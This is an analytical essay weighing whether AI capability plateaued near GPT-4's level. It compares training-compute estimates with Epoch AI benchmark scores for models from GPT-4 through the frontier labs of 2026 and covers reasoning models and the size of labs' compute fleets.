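Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, also gives an explanation for the similarity that doesn't require a ceiling. He says AI companies were in a price war because everybody knew basically the same recipe, although he adds that none of them had managed a great leap forward. If companies all know the recipe and can buy the compute, they will build similar models whether or not scaling has reached a ceiling.

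Supporters of this explanation in 2024 relied heavily on the design of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used a standard transformer without mixture of experts and fairly conventional post-training methods, yet the model did better than the original GPT-4, whose design is believed to be more complicated. They argued that leading models contained no essential secrets, and that almost any competent engineering team could build one if it paid for the compute. A simpler design might need more compute, though probably less than three times as much, and a lab can buy the extra.

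This argument refutes the idea that a GPT-4-level model required private techniques. Meta published its model's architecture, parameter count and token count, so outsiders know that a plain design with about twice GPT-4's compute was enough. The claim about GPT-4's design is weaker because it depends on leaks. Meta's data work was also less plain than its architecture, since it used language models to filter web text and write much of the post-training data. Data selection has the largest measured effects of any part of the recipe, so it is safer to say there were "no secrets" in the architecture than in the training data.

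The plain design of Llama 3.1 405B is not evidence against a ceiling. If the curve were flat above GPT-4's level, a plain design with enough compute would also reach that level and stop there. Matched inputs are enough to explain the similar capability without a ceiling, but a ceiling is still possible.

Newcomers could get the hardware. Elon Musk said in July 2024 that xAI had trained Grok-2 on 24,000 H100 chips. Together, those chips have about three times the peak speed of the ones OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. xAI was young, but its early team included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Companies that started later could also use more published research, which may be why their models of about GPT-4's size were often slightly better than GPT-4.

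This view led to the testable forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would pull ahead of other developers once their next models were ready, except possibly Meta and xAI, which could also afford very large clusters. Developers could rent enough compute for a GPT-4-level model from many suppliers, but the next generation would need more than most developers could obtain in 2024. If there were a ceiling at GPT-4's level, the smaller companies would keep up with the leaders.

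Data can be both a matched input and a ceiling. If every lab has already used most of the good public text, they all have similar data and are all limited by it. Under the refitted Hoffmann formula, adding any number of parameters to Llama 3.1 405B while keeping its 15.6 trillion training tokens would lower its loss by at most 0.04. Labs can move this limit only by finding more or better text.

There was some support for such a limit in late 2024. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* relays reports from OpenAI employees and AI researchers that companies were running short of high-quality data and that synthetic text was making new models resemble older ones. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* covers a conference that same month, where one speaker said that using large clusters to train on internet data had hit a wall, though AI progress had not. Anthropic's Dario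 Amodei told the same audience that there was no reason to expect a slowdown.

Gwern thought the data shortage was exaggerated. Common Crawl, the web archive that many labs start from, leaves out all of Twitter. Published training sets included a few million books, while Google Books holds perhaps a few hundred million. Developers could also license newspaper archives, pay graduate students to write, or use their own models to select and generate text. On this view, labs had similar data because they had all taken what was easiest to get, and a richer lab could pay for more.

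### Different budgets at the same level

The matched-inputs explanation is doubtful if the inputs did not match. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, raised this objection soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI had reportedly spent $100 million on GPT-4 and DeepSeek $5.5 million on its base model, DeepSeek-V3, but the two models were roughly equal in capability.

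Ruthenis used two functions to show why this was odd. Let f(x) = Ax and g(x) = Bx give the intelligence that two training methods produce from a budget of x. Suppose the first method produces 120 from a budget chosen more or less at random. The second method has a different budget and a different multiplier, so there is no reason for it to produce 120 as well.

Ruthenis listed five possible reasons for the match:

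- It was a coincidence.
- DeepSeek had a much stronger model in secret and had built V3 to match GPT-4 on purpose.
- DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4's outputs.
- DeepSeek had kept investing and adjusting until it reached GPT-4's level, and then stopped.
- Pre-training levels off near GPT-4, so that very different training runs all end up there.

Vladimir Nesov replied to Ruthenis that the match was a selection effect. If DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5, had been this good, people would have been discussing V2.5 instead. A company releases a series of models, each better than the last, and outsiders start asking how it caught up when it does.

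The ten models near GPT-4's level that this comparison began with show how strong this selection effect can be. They are on the list because they came close to GPT-4, so their narrow spread is not evidence for either a ceiling or matched inputs. Mistral Large used more than half of GPT-4's compute but is not on the list, and it scores about five points lower. The ten models' index scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If recipes add 2.3 points of scatter to 2 points of measurement error, the expected standard deviation is about 3 points. On a flat curve, recipes make no difference, so it is only 2. If we ignored how the models were chosen, the narrow spread would favour the ceiling by about 10 to 1.

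Nesov also objected that returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, while Ruthenis's functions f and g are straight lines through zero. With f and g, a lab with a third or three times its rival's effective compute scores 40 or 360 when the rival scores 120. On the rising curve above, the same difference in compute changes the score by about three index points, which is within the measurement error. DeepSeek's lower budget and better methods therefore had to cancel only to within a factor of a few, which makes the match much less surprising.

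The budgets also differed less than the prices suggest. DeepSeek used newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic, which both make each operation cheaper. Nesov estimated that on the same hardware, and with the compute split equally well, the costs would have differed by a factor of about three instead of nearly twenty. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* adds that the usual comparison was with GPT-4o, which was more than half a year old, and that we should expect a later model to need less compute.

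Together, these replies greatly weaken the two-function argument. Selection and logarithmic returns would produce the match even on a steadily rising curve. Ruthenis's own list also includes distillation and stopping at the target, and neither requires a ceiling. The replies do not explain why the leading labs, which had no one to copy and no obvious place to stop, had not gone further.

### How far compute had grown by early 2025

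Ruthenis had raised that question shortly before R1 came out. Models such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B matched the GPT-4 of early 2023 with fewer parameters than GPT-3. Better methods therefore seemed to be worth about a tenfold increase in size, and a model of GPT-4's size trained with those methods should have been as good as a "GPT-5". Ruthenis thought such models existed, probably including Orion and an unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus, but were not far beyond GPT-4. Ruthenis inferred that the next tenfold increase should bring even less, and that every known route to general progress had levelled off, apart from reasoning models like o1.

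A smaller parameter count is weak evidence of better methods. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B are small, but their developers trained them on so much text that training took between a third and two fifths of GPT-4's compute. Nesov made the same point and guessed that methods had improved compute efficiency by only about a factor of three since GPT-4. On the rising curve, that improvement is worth about three index points, which is too small a gain to be mistaken for a new generation.

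Raw compute had not grown much either. Nesov put the increase since GPT-4 at about fivefold, from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and doubted that any released model had made full use of it. A well-designed model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and methods three times as efficient would have nine times GPT-4's effective compute. On the rising curve, such a model would score about six points above GPT-4. Grok-2 was almost five points above GPT-4 at the end of 2024, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably further ahead. The slow progress that Ruthenis and Marcus noticed is therefore roughly what we would expect from a curve without a ceiling.

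Nesov added that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a poor basis for comparison, since GPT-3 had too little training text for its size and lacked many later improvements. The text shortage matters little, because Nesov later calculated that it had wasted only about half of GPT-3's compute. More importantly, Nesov expected training runs with 250 times GPT-4's compute in 2026 or 2027, and saw little reason to judge scaling by a ninefold increase before then.

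Another participant argued that public information could not settle the matter at all. The gain since GPT-4 can be written as

gain = b × (log₂ c + log₂ k)

where c is the growth in training compute, k the growth in efficiency, and b the number of points per doubling. Outsiders could observe the gain, but for the closed models they did not know c, k or b. A gain of four points could mean that effective compute had grown fourfold at two points per doubling, or sixteenfold at one point per doubling. The models might have been only slightly better than GPT-4 because labs had added too little compute, because they had found too few improvements, or because capability responded weakly to both. This is the best argument in the exchange, and it counts equally against anyone who was sure that the curve was still rising.

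Meta's Llama 3.1 family is a partial exception, since outsiders know its compute. Its gain per doubling of compute fell from three points to one, as it might near a ceiling. Part of that slowdown is expected anyway, because Meta trained all three models on about the same amount of text, which should make loss fall more slowly at the top. The refitted Hoffmann formula predicts that loss fell by 0.092 from the smallest model to the middle one and by 0.038 from there to the largest. The gain per 0.01 of loss therefore fell only from about 1.0 points to 0.7, and the scores are uncertain enough that the true decline could be larger or zero. Even the largest model used less than twice GPT-4's compute.

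The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, replying to Ruthenis, suggested that a delay in post-training could hide progress even if loss kept falling on schedule. Nostalgebraist used Leopold Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling", which means changes that let users get at abilities a model already has. Aschenbrenner treats unhobbling and larger pre-training runs as separate sources of progress, so that a lab can do more of either. Nostalgebraist thought that each might need the other. For example, a larger model may become able to operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, but nobody will see the ability until the developer trains the model for that kind of work. Until then, the larger model seems disappointing because the older one has already nearly maxed out the short tests that everyone uses.

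This would explain why labs reported weak returns from pre-training while they invested heavily in reasoning and computer use. A lab could distinguish this explanation from a ceiling by applying the same new post-training to a larger and a smaller base model. If nostalgebraist is right, the larger model should improve more, whereas above a true ceiling both should improve about equally. In early 2025, no one outside the labs had the base models needed for this test.

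In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis instead cited the modest improvements in xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are better evidence for a plateau because both companies had used much more compute than for their previous models.

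## Models trained with clearly unequal compute

xAI and OpenAI trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 with far more compute than GPT-4 had taken, so a ceiling at GPT-4's level and a steadily rising curve predict quite different scores for them. DeepSeek-V3 is the opposite case, a strong model that took far less. The table applies the two curves described above to these models and a few others. The predictions use training compute alone, as if nobody had improved on GPT-4's recipe since 2023. The scores come from Epoch AI's index as of September 2026.

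| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Ceiling curve | Rising curve | Index score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | 126 | 126 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Training time, hardware, company statements | 126 | 127 | 130.8 (125.8–131.9) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | 126 | 128 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |
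| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens, preliminary | 126 | 129 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | Number of chips and length of the run | 126 | 131–135 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware, company statements | 126 | 135 | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Active parameters and tokens | 121 | 121 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |

Every later model with a score did better than the rising curve predicts, presumably because training recipes have improved since GPT-4. The table uses the hardware-based compute estimate for GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI's listed figure probably comes from benchmark scores.

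### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Grok 3 is the cleanest test of more compute because xAI also built Grok-2 and neither model's compute estimate depends on benchmark scores. Grok 3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2 and scored 8.3 points higher, a gain of 2.1 points per doubling or 7 per tenfold increase. The gain within Meta's Llama 3.1 family was one to three points per doubling, so xAI's extra compute raised scores by about the usual amount.

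Given the intervals on the two scores, the gain could be roughly 5 to 12 points, or 1.2 to 3.0 per doubling. xAI's methods probably also improved between the two models, which would account for some of the gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Over the four months between the models' dates in the index, that would be a factor of 1.8, and the gain from compute alone would fall to 1.7 points per doubling. If methods had improved threefold over those four months, it would still be 1.5.

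Ruthenis was therefore right that Grok 3's improvement was modest, but a fifteenfold increase in compute should bring only a modest improvement. If there had been a ceiling at GPT-4's level, Grok 3 would have scored about 13 points lower.

GPT-4.5 is harder to judge because its compute is uncertain. On Ho and colleagues' original scale it scores 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o and 1.60 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is the better baseline because GPT-4o's compute is unknown. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 units per tenfold increase in compute within three generations of Llama models, an average of 0.39. OpenAI used between 5 and 23 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. At the average rate, that should add 0.28 to 0.53 units, and the actual gain of 0.49 falls within this range.

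So extra compute could account for the whole gain, but that would mean two years of better methods added almost nothing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the average Llama rate, GPT-4.5 fits these estimates only if OpenAI's compute was at the low end and methods improved slowly.

The estimate of 0.3 units a year is probably too high for models without long reasoning. It converts to about 7 points a year on Epoch AI's index, but the best of these models improved by only about 6 points a year from all causes combined. A straight line fitted to the nine such models that set records before GPT-4.5, starting with GPT-4, predicts a score of 134.9 for GPT-4.5's release date. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, which is above the trend and so does not suggest a ceiling. However, OpenAI may have needed an unusually large amount of compute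 to reach that score, which could mean that returns were getting smaller or that this one run was inefficient.

Llama 4 Behemoth provides very little evidence. Meta was still training it when Epoch AI estimated its compute, and the index has no score for it. Even a score would have been a weak test, because the estimated compute is only 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. That difference corresponds to about one point on the rising curve, which is less than the error in a single score.

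### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the hardware figures support this. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. InfoQ (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who noted that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many. Llama's FLOP count is 11.5 times DeepSeek-V3's. These counts imply that the chips in both runs averaged about a third of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion active ones, would imply that its chips ran at several times their peak speed.

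GPT-4o, released seven months before DeepSeek-V3, is the obvious comparison. Cloutier and colleagues ran both models on school mathematics, short programming tasks, trivia and MMLU-Pro. When scores are scaled so that the best result on each test is 100, GPT-4o averaged 95.5 and DeepSeek-V3 94.1. On Epoch AI's index, which includes harder tests, DeepSeek-V3 is about four points ahead. The software developer Aldo Cortesi, whom InfoQ quotes, found that DeepSeek-V3 tied for first with Claude Sonnet on his own practical coding examples, so the evidence doesn't come only from well-known benchmarks.

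But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less compute DeepSeek-V3 used than GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o's compute as "Not known" in its table of GPQA results, and its other figure for the model is imputed. Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison because Meta published the inputs needed to calculate its compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.1 points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. If each doubling of compute adds two points, Meta's training recipe would have needed about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek's to reach the same score. The error in the scores alone makes any multiple from 20 to 120 plausible.

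Several things probably contributed to this difference:

- **Time.** DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. At a sixfold improvement a year, that is worth a factor of about 2.
- **Architecture.** Mixture of experts saves up to about a factor of 2, and Meta did not use it.
- **Post-training.** DeepSeek's March 2025 update scored 137.1, four points more than the December version, presumably with the same base model. On the rising curve, that is as much as a fourfold increase in pre-training compute.
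- **Data.** Better text can save a large factor, but outsiders cannot inspect what either company used.
- **Other models' outputs.** If DeepSeek trained on text from a stronger model, its compute figure leaves out what it cost to train that model. Ho and colleagues drop distilled models from their analysis of compute for this reason.

The first two together explain a factor of about 4, so the other three have to explain another factor of roughly 12. It is unclear how much of that came from rivals' outputs. DeepSeek-V3 scored two points below the best model of its kind that month, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Distillation would tend to leave a follower in about that position, but so would the selection effect that Nesov described.

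Whatever the causes, compute alone clearly did not determine capability. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored two points below Grok 3, though xAI used about 140 times as much pre-training compute. Matched inputs can explain such similar scores only if "inputs" means effective compute, so that a better training recipe makes up for less raw compute. That explanation is harder to test, because outsiders mostly infer a recipe's quality from the model's scores.

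DeepSeek-V3 is also evidence against a ceiling at GPT-4's level, since it scored seven points higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. The result doesn't show what DeepSeek would have gained from more compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

From September 2024, developers added a second way to spend compute. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones with answers that a program can check, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model then writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. A lab's compute now has at least three parts:

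total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + reinforcement learning + 2 × parameters × tokens generated for users

The last term is the compute used to run the model. A 500-token reply from a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, and a 10,000-token reply takes 20 times as many. Two labs that use the same amount of compute for pre-training can therefore use very different amounts for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

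Pairs of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba show roughly how much reasoning adds to capability. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's two Qwen3 models of July 2025 are the same size and presumably share a base, but only one reasons at length.

| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
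| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 |

On the rising curve, six points correspond to about an eightfold increase in pre-training compute. Reasoning may not account for all of DeepSeek's difference, because its March update to V3 closed more than half of the gap. xAI's Grok-3 mini, which reasons at length, scored 141.0, slightly higher than the full-size Grok 3.

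GPT-5 is a frontier example of the same point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, yet it scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, 0.56 above GPT-4.5 and 0.88 above GPT-4o. If pre-training compute still described what a lab had put into a model, GPT-5 should have been weaker than GPT-4.5.

Even a single model's score now depends on how much compute the user pays for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models on its own index, found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at its highest effort setting and $2.72 one setting lower, where it scored 65. At the highest setting, it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as its predecessor, Fable 5. A fair comparison between labs would have to hold spending per answer equal, as well as the training budget.

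### The acceleration of 2024

Frontier progress sped up around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew 90% faster after April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in the growth of the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A later Epoch AI analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and finds that scores rose by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the others.

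The date of the change is not very reliable. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model and at the end of a year in which hardly anyone improved on GPT-4, so the faster pace partly reflects the end of that pause. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set. Epoch AI's later analysis also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper trend includes gains from better data, better methods and larger pre-training runs.

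Later scores rule out a general ceiling at GPT-4's level, whenever the bend occurred. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an index score of 162.5, 36 points above GPT-4. Even leaving reasoning aside, GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4.

It does not settle how much of the progress comes from larger pre-training runs. At Grok 3's rate of 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 23 points between Grok 3 and Claude Fable 5 would take over 2,000 times Grok 3's compute, or about 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 35% of peak speed, all of those chips would need about 50 years to complete such a run. Most of the progress since early 2025 must have come from something other than larger pre-training runs, though they may have contributed a little or a moderate amount.

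Models without long reasoning may have kept improving at the old pace. The slower of Epoch AI's two lines, extended to May 2026, reaches about 143. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released that month for quick replies, scored 143.6, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Instant version may be a smaller model and may have learned from reasoning models during training. But it gives no sign that pre-training had stopped helping or had begun to help more.

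If returns to pre-training compute are slow, another tenfold increase still adds about seven points, and a lab can compare that with the gain from spending the same money on reinforcement learning or longer answers. If pre-training has reached a hard ceiling, the increase adds nothing. Labs had a good reason to put money into reasoning in 2025 in either case, because it was cheaper to add, so the fact that they did so is not evidence of a ceiling.

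### The leading labs in 2026

The leading labs' scores are still fairly close together. The next table gives the highest score of each of the top eight developers in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. It also gives the estimated size of five American labs' computing fleets at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Fleet sizes are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

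| Developer | Best model in the index | Score | Fleet, December 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | – |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |
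| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are tied within the scores' margin of error, and the other six developers are five to seven points behind. At 14 points a year, seven points is about six months of progress. The ten models near GPT-4's level in 2023 and 2024 spanned 4.6 points, but progress was slower then, so that gap was about nine months of progress. By this measure, the top developers of 2026 are at least as close as the earlier group was.

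The order differs on other tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own agent benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Three Anthropic models lead Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests AI agents on searching client records and preparing tax work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, and such a strict rule can make models of similar quality look far apart. Still, a firm choosing a model for that work would not consider Sonnet, Astra and Argon interchangeable.

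The ranking has kept changing since September. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 put OpenAI second on its index, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than the previous version at a 17% lower cost per task.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) estimates the size of computing fleets from company disclosures, press reports, power capacity and spending, with some guesswork about how uncertain each input is. These estimates improve on what outsiders had for 2024 because they do not depend on benchmark scores. Among the five labs, the largest fleet is 2.8 times the smallest. The order of the fleets does not match the order of the scores. Anthropic has the highest score with the third-largest fleet, and SpaceXAI scores slightly higher than Meta with about 60% of its compute. Five labs are too few to reveal much of a relation when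 the differences in compute and scores are this small and the intervals are so wide.

These figures also don't show how much compute went into any one model, because labs also use their fleets to serve customers and run experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. At 35% of peak speed, OpenAI's fleet could complete a training run the size of Grok 3's in about nine days. Two labs with equal fleets could therefore choose very different sizes for their largest runs, and labs haven't disclosed those sizes for the newest closed models. The leading labs are known to have fleets of broadly similar size, but whether they trained their models with similar compute is unknown.

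The first edition of the estimates covers no Chinese labs, but Epoch AI mentions them as an example of developers that are competitive despite having fewer resources. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek do have much smaller fleets, their scores fit the pattern of DeepSeek-V3, which used less compute and was a few months behind the best models. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models, most of which are now Chinese, caught up with each new generation of closed models in half the time they had taken with the previous one. Distillation and published methods would both help open models catch up.

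The labs' spending suggests that they still expect more compute to be useful, but it is weak evidence about pre-training in particular. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend that much if more compute had stopped being useful. But the same chips can serve a billion users, run reinforcement learning or pre-train a larger model, so we can't infer from the budget what return OpenAI expects from a larger pre-training run.
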